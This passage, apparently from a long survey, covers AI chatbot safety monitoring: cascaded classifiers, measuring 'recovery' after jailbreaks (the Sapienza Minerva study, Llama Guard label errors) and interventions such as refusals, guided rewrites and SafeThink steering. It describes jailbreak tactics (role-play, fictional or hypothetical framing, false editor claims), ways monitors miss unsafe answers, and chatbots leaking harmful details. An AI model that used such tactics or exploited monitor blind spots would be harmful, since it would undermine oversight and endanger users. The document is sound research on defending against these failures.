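Now suppose 1% of the exchanges are unsafe, each check catches 95% of the unsafe exchanges it sees, and the second has a false positive rate of 2%. If the errors of the two checks are independent, the results are:

| System | Cost in units | Unsafe exchanges caught (of 10,000) | Safe exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 1,000,000 | 9,500 | 40,500 |
| Second check on everything | 20,000,000 | 9,500 | 19,800 |
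| Both in sequence | 2,000,000 | 9,025 | 810 |

The two checks together produce far fewer false alarms because both must flag an exchange to raise an alarm. The reduction would be smaller in practice, since the second check is more likely to flag a safe exchange that the first has wrongly flagged.

The 500 unsafe exchanges that the first check misses never reach the second. The operator can reduce these misses by lowering the first threshold. If the first check sent 10% of exchanges to the second and caught 99% of the unsafe ones, the pair would catch 9,405 unsafe exchanges and use 3,000,000 units. Misses are harder to fix this way when the first check scores a particular kind of unsafe exchange too low. For example, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that humour sometimes lowered a probe's score on serious conversations. In the same study, a two-stage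 system performed about as well as the strongest single model tested, Llama-3.3-70B, using a fraction of the computation.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first system used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers as the chatbot wrote them. Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the two classifiers increased the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

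For the 2026 successor, Anthropic first replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges each answer together with its request. This cost 50% more, so the company added a smaller classifier in front, which cost about a third as much per exchange and passed on about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Because the smaller classifier read every exchange, it accounted for 77% of the total cost. The final version replaces it with a probe, which passes on about 5.5% of traffic. For those exchanges, the system combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier.

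All the figures below are Anthropic's own. A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
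| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

If the rebuilt first system added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, as the original did, the final version would add less than 1%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's main comparison suggests. The company compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it published in 2025, but the rebuilt first system refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate versions refused less often than the final one. At 0.05%, a million requests would lead to 500 refusals, but some of these may be correct, so the figure isn't a false positive rate.

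The evidence on jailbreaks is also less certain than it appears in the table. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. If its true rate were the same as the first system's, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Expert testers outside the main programme also found jailbreaks that worked across the forbidden questions on the version with two classifiers.

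These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A moderator for harassment, self-harm or fraud would judge many more borderline conversations, so its first check might send more than 5.5% of traffic for further checking, and its refusal rate could be much higher.

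## How is recovery measured, and does the moderator change the result?

Researchers measure recovery by having a moderator label every answer in a conversation, then looking for the first safe answer after an unsafe one. The result depends heavily on the moderator. On the same 597 conversations, one version of Llama Guard found 124 recoveries and another found 73. Labelling errors are a bigger problem for measuring recovery than for detecting unsafe content, because an unsafe answer that the moderator misses in the middle of an attack is counted as a recovery.

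### The Sapienza experiment

Sorokoletova and colleagues presented the main study, from Sapienza University of Rome, at a workshop of the AAAI conference on AI research in January 2026. They studied whether a chatbot returns to safe answers without outside help. They gave 48 students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English text. The students wrote mostly in Italian and tried to get the model to express gender or racial bias, reveal private information, help with harm or make things up.

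*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes the full collection of 1,364 conversations, including 185 successful attacks. For the recovery study, the researchers dropped tasks that Llama Guard's categories don't cover, such as making the chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. When a student had tried several variants of one attack, they kept only the longest and most refined. This left 597 conversations. The paper reports 2,454 turns, or about four per conversation, but also 7,635 messages, which would make about six two-message turns per conversation.

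Llama Guard 3-1B, which has about 1 billion parameters, then labelled each message and each answer without intervening.

### Building a safety trajectory

Suppose a reader has the following conversation with the library chatbot, which isn't allowed to give endings away (0 means safe and 1 means unsafe):

| Turn | Reader | Label | Chatbot | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what the story is about | 0 | Describes the opening | 0 |
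| 2 | Claims to be the editor and asks who did it | 1 | Names the gardener | 1 |
| 3 | Asks which clue gave him away | 1 | Explains the clue | 1 |
| 4 | Asks what is on the last page | 1 | Refuses | 0 |
| 5 | Asks whether the gardener confesses | 1 | Refuses | 0 |
| 6 | Asks for the last chapter "for an essay" | 1 | Summarises it | 1 |
| 7 | Asks when the library closes | 0 | Gives the time | 0 |
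| 8 | Asks for another book | 0 | Recommends one | 0 |

Misalignment length is the number of consecutive turns in which the chatbot gives unsafe answers before it recovers. The stretch that starts at turn 2 has a length of 2 and the stretch at turn 6 has a length of 1, so the average is 1.5. Recovery duration is the number of turns for which the chatbot then stays safe. The recovery at turn 4 is temporary because it lasts two turns before the chatbot gives another unsafe answer at turn 6. The recovery at turn 7 is absolute, meaning it lasts until the conversation ends.

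"Absolute" is a strong word for the recovery at turn 7, because the reader had stopped asking about the ending and the conversation finished one turn later. Sorokoletova and colleagues define recovery duration as the time the chatbot stays safe while the attack continues, so turns 7 and 8 arguably shouldn't count. In their real example conversation, both recoveries follow user messages that Llama Guard labelled safe. Their results don't separate recoveries under attack from recoveries after a harmless message, so we can't tell from them how often Minerva recovered under attack.

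Separating them would require reliable labels for the users' messages, which are hard to get. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' side of 91 conversations in which an attack had succeeded. It recognised 66% of them as attempted jailbreaks, and 78% when it also had a list of jailbreak techniques.

"Recovery rate" can also describe recovery within a single reply. *Self-ReSET* (2026) uses it for chatbots that reason before answering and defines it as the share of replies with unsafe reasoning that still end in a safe final answer. This rate can't be compared with recovery over several turns.

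### What two versions of Llama Guard found

The researchers repeated the labelling with Llama Guard 3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. The conversations were the same, so every difference below comes from the moderator:

| Measure | Llama Guard 3-1B | Llama Guard 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unsafe answer | 202 | 193 |
| Conversations with a recovery | 87 | 66 |
| Conversations with several recoveries | 19 | 5 |
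| Recoveries in total (sum over harm categories) | 124 | 73 |
| Average length of conversations with a recovery | 9.8 turns | 8.3 turns |
| Average turns before recovery | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Average misalignment length | 1.63 turns | 2.14 turns |
| Average recovery duration | 3.69 turns | 2.34 turns |

The 5.4-turn figure comes from the project page by Sorokoletova and colleagues, which also gives 65 conversations with a recovery instead of 66.

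Minerva recovers sooner and stays safe for over a turn longer when measured with the smaller moderator than with the larger one. Sorokoletova and colleagues suggest that the larger moderator may be stricter or less reliable, and so may break up stretches of safe answers. That explanation doesn't fit the rest of the table well. The larger moderator flagged slightly fewer conversations, and it found fewer with several recoveries, although breaking up safe stretches should usually increase that number.

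Part of the gap in recovery duration probably comes from how many turns were left after the recovery began. Conversations in which the larger moderator detected a recovery lasted 8.3 turns on average, and 5.4 of those came before the recovery, leaving about three. With the smaller moderator, more than five were left. A recovery can't outlast the conversation, so the measured duration was likely to be shorter with the larger moderator even if Minerva was equally resistant after every recovery.

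The table also can't show how often Minerva fails to recover. The smaller moderator found no recovery in 115 of its 202 unsafe conversations, or 57%. But students usually moved on to a new task once an attack had worked, so many of these conversations probably ended before Minerva could recover. A fairer measure would be the share of unsafe answers followed by a safe one, counting only those that have another turn after them. The researchers plan to encourage longer attacks in the next edition of the challenge.

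Even random labels produce recoveries. In a very long conversation, a program that flagged one answer in three at random would find an average misalignment length of 1.5 turns and an average recovery duration of 3. The smaller moderator's averages are close to these, at 1.63 and 3.69, though the comparison is rough because real conversations are short. Averages of this size therefore aren't evidence of a real pattern until researchers compare them with averages from the same labels in shuffled order, although the similarity doesn't show that Llama Guard labelled at random. The check seems especially worthwhile for Llama Guard 3-1B, because it did no better than chance in the Poly-Guard test by Kang and colleagues.

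### Why the result for hate reverses

Sorokoletova and colleagues also compared harm categories, and kept the five with at least five recoveries under both moderators:

| Category | Recoveries (3-1B / 3-8B) | Misalignment length (3-1B / 3-8B) | Recovery duration (3-1B / 3-8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 28 / 9 | 1.82 / 1.78 | 2.61 / 2.50 |
| Hate | 28 / 27 | 1.25 / 2.63 | 5.81 / 2.28 |
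| Non-violent crimes | 9 / 5 | 1.33 / 1.80 | 2.17 / 2.67 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 6 / 8 | 2.83 / 2.25 | 2.25 / 2.20 |
| Privacy | 14 / 10 | 2.00 / 2.30 | 3.83 / 1.17 |

The paper concludes that Minerva recovers best in the two crime categories and hate, and worst in weapons and privacy. It suggests this is because the rules on crime and hate are more explicit, which may make it easier for a chatbot to correct itself.

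The result for hate depends on the moderator. With Llama Guard 3-1B, hate has the shortest misalignment and the longest recovery of the five categories. With Llama Guard 3-8B, it has the longest misalignment and only the third longest recovery. Hate looks good in the combined results because its recovery duration with the smaller moderator, 5.81 turns, is so high. The project page lists violent crimes and intellectual property as the most recoverable categories and omits hate. But the larger moderator found only three recoveries for intellectual property, below the paper's minimum of five.

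Hate also accounts for most of the difference between the two moderators in overall misalignment length. The averages are 1.63 turns for the smaller moderator and 2.14 for the larger one when hate is included, and 1.74 and 1.85 when it is excluded. The moderators therefore seem to differ mainly in which answers they label as hateful, and much less in how long other kinds of misalignment last.

There is little evidence on the other categories. The larger moderator found five recoveries for non-violent crimes, so one misalignment lasting five turns longer would have raised the average from 1.8 to 2.8. Privacy has the second-longest recovery under one moderator and the shortest under the other. Violent crimes is the only category in which both averages stay about the same, though the number of recoveries falls from 28 to 9.

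### How well the labels match human judgement

The challenge's organisers labelled each conversation by hand, according to whether the attack had succeeded. The researchers compared these labels with Llama Guard's, counting a conversation as safe only if Llama Guard had labelled every answer safe. The smaller moderator's results matched the hand labels on 77.08% of conversations and the larger one's on 69.54%.

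Despite these percentages, the annotators considered most of the flagged conversations safe. They agreed with the smaller moderator on 77.08% of the 597 conversations, or about 460. The paper reports that both judged 16.09% of these unsafe, which is about 74. The smaller moderator had flagged 202 conversations, so the annotators considered the other 128 or so (63%) safe. Of the 193 conversations the larger moderator flagged, the annotators considered about 63 unsafe.

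The smaller moderator detected a recovery in 87 conversations, but only 74 conversations were unsafe according to both the moderator and the annotators. The annotators therefore considered at least 13 of the 87 safe.

The same figures imply two different totals for the conversations the annotators labelled unsafe. The smaller moderator disagreed with the annotators on about 137 conversations. It had flagged 128 of these, so only the annotators considered the other 9 unsafe. Adding the 74 that both the moderator and the annotators labelled unsafe gives a total of about 83. The same calculation for the larger moderator gives about 116. At least one total must be wrong, because the annotators' labels don't depend on the moderator.

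The lower figure is more plausible. Giarrusso and colleagues report 91 successful attacks in the full collection, excluding tasks about hidden instructions and similar restrictions. If both papers used the same labels, the smaller selection can't contain 116 successful attacks. This suggests a mistake in the published figures for the larger moderator, so its full table of errors can't be reconstructed.

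With either total, both moderators agreed with the annotators less often than a program that never flags anything would. Such a program would agree with them on 81% of the conversations if 116 were unsafe, and on 86% if 83 were.

Llama Guard can disagree with the annotators without being wrong, because they judged whether the whole attack succeeded, while it classified each answer. If a student asked for a table of insults and Minerva wrote one rude sentence and then refused, the annotators could reasonably record a failed attack and Llama Guard an unsafe answer. *SafeDream* (2026) describes deciding when a jailbreak has succeeded as a recognised open problem. Some studies count an attack as successful if any answer is unsafe, and others look only at the last answer. The reader's attack on the library chatbot would count as successful only under the first rule.

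Labels for whole conversations also can't show whether Llama Guard got the timing right. If it flagged the right conversations but always one turn late, it could still agree perfectly with the annotators, even though many of its recoveries would be recorded at the wrong turn. Sorokoletova and colleagues call their results preliminary and recommend labelling each turn by hand in future work.

### How a wrong label creates a recovery

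Suppose a chatbot gives five unsafe answers in a row. The moderator flags the first and has an independent 20% chance of missing each of the other four. The chance that it flags all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In the other 59% of cases, it misses at least one and records a recovery that never happened. A 20% miss rate is realistic, since Llama Guard 4 missed about 18% of unsafe answers in the test by Waibl and colleagues.

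| Miss rate | False recovery in 5 unsafe answers | False recovery in 10 unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 37% |
| 10% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 59% | 87% |

In the Sapienza study, conversations with recoveries were much longer than average. This may be partly because longer conversations give the moderator more chances to make a mistake, though they also give the chatbot more chances to recover.

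A false alarm has a similar effect. If all five answers are safe but the moderator wrongly flags the third, the trajectory shows a misalignment at turn 3 and a recovery at turn 4, although neither happened. With a false positive rate of 5% per answer and independent errors, about 18% of harmless five-turn conversations would contain at least one false recovery. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 128 conversations that the annotators considered safe. For conversations of average length, a false positive rate of 4% to 7% per answer would be enough to produce all 128.

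Wrong labels also distort the length of each stretch:

| What happened | Chatbot's labels | Recoveries | Average misalignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 | 4 |
| The moderator misses the second unsafe answer | 0 1 0 1 1 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The moderator misses the last unsafe answer | 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 | 3 |

A moderator that misses more unsafe answers can therefore make a chatbot appear to recover more often and faster.

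Real errors aren't independent, and some depend on what the user writes. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that moderators were more likely to flag a safe answer if the request before it was harmful. The best moderator was also weak at spotting harmful answers to safe requests. If Llama Guard does the same, it would mark some real refusals as unsafe while an attack continues. It would also miss some unsafe answers after the user switches to an innocent-looking message, and these would be counted as recoveries. Both errors would make recovery seem to depend more on the user backing off than it does.

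The wording of an attack can matter too. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) tested language models as judges of whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request. All the conventional models with 7 to 9 billion parameters underreported compliance. On one set of answers they found none, while larger models and people found a substantial amount. Small judges often classed answers as evasive when the request was written as fiction or in the past tense. If a user turned to fiction halfway through an attack, such a judge could mistake continued compliance for a recovery. Role-play and fictional scenarios appeared in 51% of the full Sapienza collection, so this problem may well have affected the recovery study, though Llama Guard isn't the same kind of judge.

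### Following a conversation past the first unsafe answer

Many tests of multi-turn attacks stop once the chatbot gives an unsafe answer, so recovery cannot be observed. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) continued each conversation for up to 51 answers. They tested three open models on two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every answer. The share of safe answers was 85% to 100% at the start, 38% to 61% at the sixth answer and 15% to 44% at the last.

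These shares don't show how many conversations recovered. Suppose that at each turn, 30 of 100 conversations have a safe answer. They could be the same 30 each time, with no recoveries. Or 14 could recover at each turn while another 14 go wrong, and the share would still be 30%. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to count how many conversations move from unsafe to safe at each turn.

The declining share suggests that recoveries, if there were many, were mostly temporary. Llama Guard 4 labelled more of the simulated user's messages safe over time, yet the chatbots' answers kept getting worse, so milder messages didn't bring the chatbots back to safety overall. But Salmani and Lewis point out that the user could have pursued the same goal in indirect language that Llama Guard 4 missed. The moderator may also have been more likely to flag a borderline answer after a conversation full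 of harmful requests. Salmani and Lewis used only one moderator, and they recommend that future evaluations measure recovery after partial compliance.

### Recovery judged by physicians

The best evidence on labelling errors comes from a medical test in which physicians labelled each answer. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 conversations of three user messages each. In each conversation, a user with a serious condition says they plan to treat it without a doctor and asks about medicines, then asks twice more in different ways. Eight chatbots received the same messages, and GPT-4o labelled their 12,000 answers as safe, unsafe or "leaky", meaning that the answer revealed relevant information without giving usable guidance.

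Every second answer has a third one after it, and the user never gives up the plan. The test therefore avoids two weaknesses of the Sapienza data, conversations that end too early and recoveries that follow a harmless change of subject. Of 2,521 unsafe second answers, 495, or 20%, came before a safe third answer. The rates for each chatbot follow from the published counts:

| Chatbot | Unsafe second answers | Followed by a safe third answer | Recovery rate |
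|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 202 | 106 | 52% |
| Grok 4.3 | 129 | 67 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 260 | 85 | 33% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 367 | 67 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 361 | 59 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 329 | 53 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 456 | 42 | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 417 | 16 | 4% |

Chatbots that gave fewer unsafe second answers generally also recovered more often, so here recovery doesn't look like a skill separate from refusing in the first place.

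Some recoveries may happen only because the second question is easier to answer safely. Among conversations with a safe first answer, 80% of second answers were unsafe when the user asked what other people in the same situation take, but only 22% were unsafe when the user asked about getting medicine from a pharmacy. A chatbot that answers the first question unsafely and then refuses the pharmacy question would count as having recovered, even if it would have refused that question at any point.

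The recovery rate also depends on whether leaky answers count as safe. If they do, 26% of the unsafe second answers led to a recovery, compared with 20% if only fully safe answers count.

Two physicians independently labelled all three answers in 400 of the conversations, then settled their disagreements together. GPT-4o matched the physicians' label on 94.3% of single answers but did noticeably worse on recoveries, because identifying a recovery requires two correct labels in a row. The physicians found 46 recoveries after an unsafe second answer and GPT-4o found 40. They agreed on 33, so GPT-4o missed 13 real recoveries and reported 7 false ones.

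Similar totals can hide such errors. GPT-4o and the physicians each found 11 conversations in which the chatbot gave two safe answers and then an unsafe one, but only 7 conversations were on both lists. A moderator can estimate reasonably well how often chatbots recover and still be wrong about many individual conversations. These errors matter most to researchers studying what a chatbot did differently when it recovered.

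A correctly labelled recovery doesn't undo the harm either. In one of the conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to name a medicine, named several when the user called the question hypothetical, then refused again and pointed out that it had already given the names. The third answer is a recovery, but the user still has the information. *SafetyDrift* (2026), a study of AI agents, treats any agent that has broken the rules as permanently unsafe. That makes sense for leaked data or a revealed ending, but a chatbot that has insulted someone can still improve by stopping.

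## Which interventions bring a chatbot back to safe answers?

Telling a chatbot why the moderator flagged its answer makes it somewhat more likely to write an acceptable replacement than asking it to try again. A short safety reminder early in a chatbot's reasoning can stop most jailbreaks in tests. But the main experiments on chatbots end after one repaired answer, so they don't show whether an intervention keeps the conversation safe over later turns. An intervention's success rate also has to exceed the rate at which chatbots recover without help, which was about 20% in Jamil and Schmitt's medical test.

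Suppose a reader claims to be a novel's editor, the library chatbot writes "It was the gardener", and the moderator flags this before the reader sees it. The system has several options:

| Intervention | What the chatbot receives | What the reader sees | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | Nothing | "I can't discuss that" | The chatbot names the gardener when next asked |
| Fresh attempt | The same conversation again | A new answer | The new answer gives the ending away too |
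| Guided rewrite | Its answer and the reason for the flag | A revised answer | "It was the man with the muddy boots" |
| Steering | A reminder, or a push towards safer words, while it writes | An answer that changes course | The chatbot ignores the reminder or refuses harmless questions |
| Removal | The conversation without the unsafe exchange | A conversation that carries on | The reader asks again |

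### A fixed refusal

A fixed refusal is the most reliable way to make the current reply safe, because no model has to write anything new. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) describes a system that forces the chatbot to output a fixed refusal whenever a detector fires. Its best-balanced detector caught 79% of harmful prompts and blocked 22% of harmless ones. These figures don't measure whether the chatbot would handle the next request safely.

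The chatbot's next answer may depend on whether the operator stores the refusal or the original answer in the conversation history. A stored refusal could make the chatbot more likely to decline again. If the history still contains the original answer, which names the gardener, the chatbot may no longer treat the name as secret. Researchers who test fixed refusals therefore need to report which version the chatbot receives.

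### A fresh attempt

In a fresh attempt, the chatbot responds to the same conversation again without any explanation, so success depends on chance. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being safe, three attempts will produce at least one safe answer 87.5% of the time. If the chance is only 1%, 20 attempts will produce one about 18% of the time.

After a successful jailbreak, resampling a chatbot's next reasoning step may not be enough to make it safe. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, tested this on three models that write out their reasoning. At a given point in the reasoning, they sampled up to 20 possible next steps and kept the one that a safety model scored highest. On average, even that step scored below the safety threshold. When they added a short reminder, two samples were enough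 to pass it.

Letting a chatbot try again works better on milder failures. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) gave chatbots up to three more tries at answers that had failed a quality and safety check, and 49% passed.

### A rewrite guided by the moderator's reasons

*Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this idea, uses a second copy of the chatbot as a critic. If the critic finds a problem in the user's message, the system adds a warning that begins "your conscience says" before the chatbot answers. The critic then checks the answer and writes a corrected version if it finds a problem.

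Pisano and colleagues tested chatbots that critique their own answers on 84 jailbreak prompts, with GPT-4 judging the results. With the critic, unsafe answers fell from 40% to 8% for GPT-3.5, but only from 57% to 46% for Llama 2 7B and from 52% to 48% for Mistral 7B. Mistral often recognised a problem and still gave the dangerous details. Some types of attack worked better with the critic. Prompts that hid a request in a story succeeded on Llama 2 three times out of five without the critic and five times out of five with it, though that is a very small sample. The models are old, but the result suggests that weaker chatbots are worse at critiquing their own answers. The test included no harmless prompts, so it didn't measure how often the critic would make a good answer worse.

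Verma and colleagues compared rewriting with retrying on the same answers. They gave 1,200 prompts on subjects such as health, law and programming to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An automatic evaluator scored 4,276 answers from 0 to 10 on eight criteria, including safety, privacy, reliability and transparency. 426 answers scored below the pass mark of 7, and each went through three treatments, with up to three rounds in each:

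| Treatment | Passed on all eight criteria | Passed on five criteria | Usefulness afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same chatbot tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same chatbot revises with the failed criteria and reasons | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| A separate safety-trained model rewrites the answer | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The five criteria leave out transparency, accountability and inclusivity. More than 80% of all answers failed on these, whether or not they had other faults. The original answers averaged 4.70 for usefulness.

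The gap the paper emphasises, 97% versus 49%, is between treatments that differ in both the feedback and the model that writes the new answer. Feedback alone accounts for the difference between the first two rows, about 11 points on all eight criteria and 7 points on five criteria. The separate model's rewrites passed most often but lost about a fifth of their usefulness. They also don't show that the chatbot had returned to safe answers, because a different model wrote them.

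Even the smaller gain from feedback is uncertain. More answers passed after revision with feedback than after plain retries, but the average final score was no higher (6.71 versus 6.72). Feedback also made 21 of the 426 answers worse.

Only 0.9% of all the answers, or about 38 of 4,276, initially failed on safety, while 20% failed on reliability. The experiment is therefore mostly about improving mediocre answers, and an operator can't assume that a chatbot under attack would respond to feedback in the same way.

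A rewriting system's success rate also depends on whether a refusal counts as a success. *CR4T* (2026) rewrites chatbot answers to teenagers when they are unsafe or when they refuse without offering any help. It counts a rewrite as a recovery only if the result is safe and isn't a refusal. By this rule, 96% of rewrites succeeded for Qwen-2.5-7B, 70% for Mistral-7B and 34% for Llama-3.1-8B. A fixed refusal would score 0% by the same rule, but 100% if any safe answer counted. *CR4T* also found that rewriting every answer didn't give the best balance between reducing unsafe answers and reducing refusals.

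### Does the reason help, or only the interruption?

The most direct comparisons of blocking an action with and without an explanation involve tool-using agents. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models as customer service agents for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. A program checked each action against formal rules before it took effect. When it blocked an action, one version of the program reported only that the action had not gone through, while the other also gave the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

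| | No check | Bare block | Block with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Actions blocked | n/a | 983 | 719 |
| Blocked actions the agent recovered from | n/a | 34 | 48 |
| Tasks in which a separate judge found a violation | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |

The explanation clearly reduced pointless repetition, but whether it made the agents more successful or safer is less clear. The two-point rise in completed tasks could be due to chance, the largest model did worse with hints than without them, and the judge found slightly more violations. The agents also ran each task only once per version, and random differences could send two runs in different directions before any block occurred, so the comparison was between different conversations on the same tasks.

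Verma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment, on agents that make tool calls. Agents made unsafe calls in 10.6% of runs without a check, 7.7% with a check before each call, and 7.1% when the system also let the agent revise its plan after a block. The check helped, but the further drop with revision could easily be due to chance.

The content of the feedback may sometimes hardly matter. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave agents a language model's forecast of what their next action would lead to. When the system used the forecast to hold back risky actions and ask for a revision, safety scores on office-type tasks rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100 for all four models tested. When the forecast was only advice, scores fell for two of the four. Even when the researchers corrupted the forecasts, the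 agents could still be safer than with no forecast.

Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent stop and reconsider. If so, comparing an explained block with no block would overstate the explanation's effect. A fairer comparison would include a group that is interrupted with an empty or irrelevant message, like a placebo in a medical trial. Interruptions also have drawbacks. Holding back risky actions used more than six times as many tokens on the office-type tasks, and one model's task completion score fell from 86 to 77.

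No kind of feedback helps when the moderator misses the problem. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), a Claude agent carried out 45 ordinary computer tasks with hidden traps, such as clearing YouTube entries from a browser history without deleting the rest. A Gemini model checked each action, explained any block and allowed up to two revisions. With these checks, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, while safe completions stayed at 28. Feedback turned one unsafe run into a safe one, and the checks stopped another unsafe run and one that had been safe without them. In a separate test on actions from similar tasks, the Gemini model classified only half of them correctly, so most of the agent's mistakes probably never triggered feedback.

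### Steering the chatbot's reasoning

Steering changes what the chatbot writes next, before the answer is complete. One method, which Aswal and Hudelot describe but don't test, raises the probability of words that lead to a refusal. Another adds text to the chatbot's reasoning.

Ghosal and colleagues use the second method in a system called SafeThink. The chatbot writes one step of reasoning, and Llama Guard 3 scores it on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is negative, the system discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples new steps. Otherwise, the chatbot continues.

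To find that phrase, the researchers had GPT-4 suggest short corrections for unsafe reasoning. For each suggestion, they estimated how often the next step would pass the threshold and measured how much the phrase changed the model's usual wording, because a large change could spoil good reasoning. "Wait, think again" didn't get the models past the threshold, but phrases that mentioned safety did. The content of the interruption therefore mattered, unlike the content of the corrupted forecasts.

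The tests of SafeThink covered six open models that take both pictures and text, and four collections of jailbreaks. GPT-4 judged the results, counting an attack as successful if at least one of three attempts produced harmful content in the reasoning or the answer. Attacks from one collection succeeded against LlamaV-o1 63% of the time without SafeThink and 6% with it. The average rate across the models fell from 44% to 5%, while the best rival method reduced it to 31%. SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to an average response.

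In most cases, steering was only needed near the start of the chatbot's reasoning. The researchers steered the first few steps and then switched steering off. The attack success rate dropped steeply with one to three steps of steering, and more steering made little further difference. They suggest that a chatbot forms its plan early and then elaborates on it, so a correction at the start changes everything that follows.

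With SafeThink, the models' accuracy on a set of picture-based maths problems stayed at about 63.5%. That doesn't show whether SafeThink makes a chatbot refuse harmless questions about medicine or crime. Llama Guard is unlikely to flag maths problems, but it might flag a nurse's question about an overdose and trigger the reminder at every step.

SafeThink corrects the chatbot within a single answer, before the user has read it. If it steers the chatbot away from a harmful plan at turn 2, the chatbot could produce the same plan at turn 3, and SafeThink would have to catch it again.

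### Planning a way out

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that blocking an AI system's action isn't always safe. If the system is steering a car towards an obstacle, a moderator that only blocks its next command may let the car crash. The paper borrows the safety filter from control theory, the branch of engineering that keeps machines such as aircraft within safe limits.

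A safety filter has a monitor, a fallback strategy and a rule for switching between the normal controller and the fallback. The monitor works with a margin, which is the distance from failure. It estimates the best result still available:

Safety value = the largest minimum margin that any strategy can achieve from now on

Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and needs 20 metres to stop. If it brakes now, it will stop 10 metres from the wall, so its safety value is 10. If it drives another 15 metres first, the value will be −5 and a crash will be unavoidable. A monitor that checks only whether the next action causes a crash would react too late, so a safety filter switches to the fallback while the value is still positive.

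Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model to estimate this value and to choose the fallback action. It practised in a simulator, which supplied the outcomes. They call the result ReGuard and tested it on three tasks:

| Simulated task | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past obstacles | 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 77% |
| Keeping a shopping cart under $50 | 5 of 8 carts for the same small model without the training | 7 of 8 carts |
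| Advising a simulated driver | 45% for the driver alone | 64% |

GPT-4o also kept seven of the eight carts under budget, without special training. In the driving advice test, a separate system supplied the correct manoeuvre, so ReGuard only had to decide when to give advice and how to phrase it. It intervened at 62% of the driver's decisions.

The driving task also shows why researchers need to vary the moderator and the intervention separately. Pandya and colleagues trained a second monitor, modelled on Llama Guard, to predict whether the next action would cause an immediate crash. When this monitor stopped the car, there were few crashes, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. Adding a fallback driver helped little because the monitor handed over control too late. When one such driver controlled the car throughout, it did almost as well as the best possible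 system.

All three tasks are very different from chat moderation. A chatbot can usually refuse at any point, so it rarely runs out of safe options. Looking ahead is more useful when a refusal could do harm, such as when a user has taken an overdose and needs to know whom to call. The method would also need a simulator that reliably shows whether a conversation ended well, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that such simulators are lacking in many areas. Their own monitor was also overconfident, and detected only 56% of the actions from which its fallback would fail to recover.

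### Removing the unsafe turn

The system can also delete the unsafe exchange from the history before the chatbot writes its next answer. Every other intervention leaves the user's original request in the history, and Anthropic warns that it can trigger the same classifier again. An earlier unsafe answer might also make another unsafe answer more likely, because a chatbot tends to continue in the style of the text it is given.

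Deleting an exchange from the chatbot's history also has weaknesses. The reader may remember the answer and write, "You said it was the gardener, so what was his motive?" The chatbot then has the secret again, with no record of how the reader learned it. Deletion can also remove harmless details that the reader expects the chatbot to remember. If the moderator also loses the deleted turns, a user can spread an attack over several deletions without the moderator noticing. An operator could avoid this by giving the moderator the full conversation and the chatbot the shortened one.

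It is still unclear how well removing unsafe content from the conversation history works. Pisano and colleagues, Verma and colleagues, and Ghosal and colleagues all end their chatbot tests after one answer, so they don't measure how the history affects the next turn.

### When the moderator grades its own work

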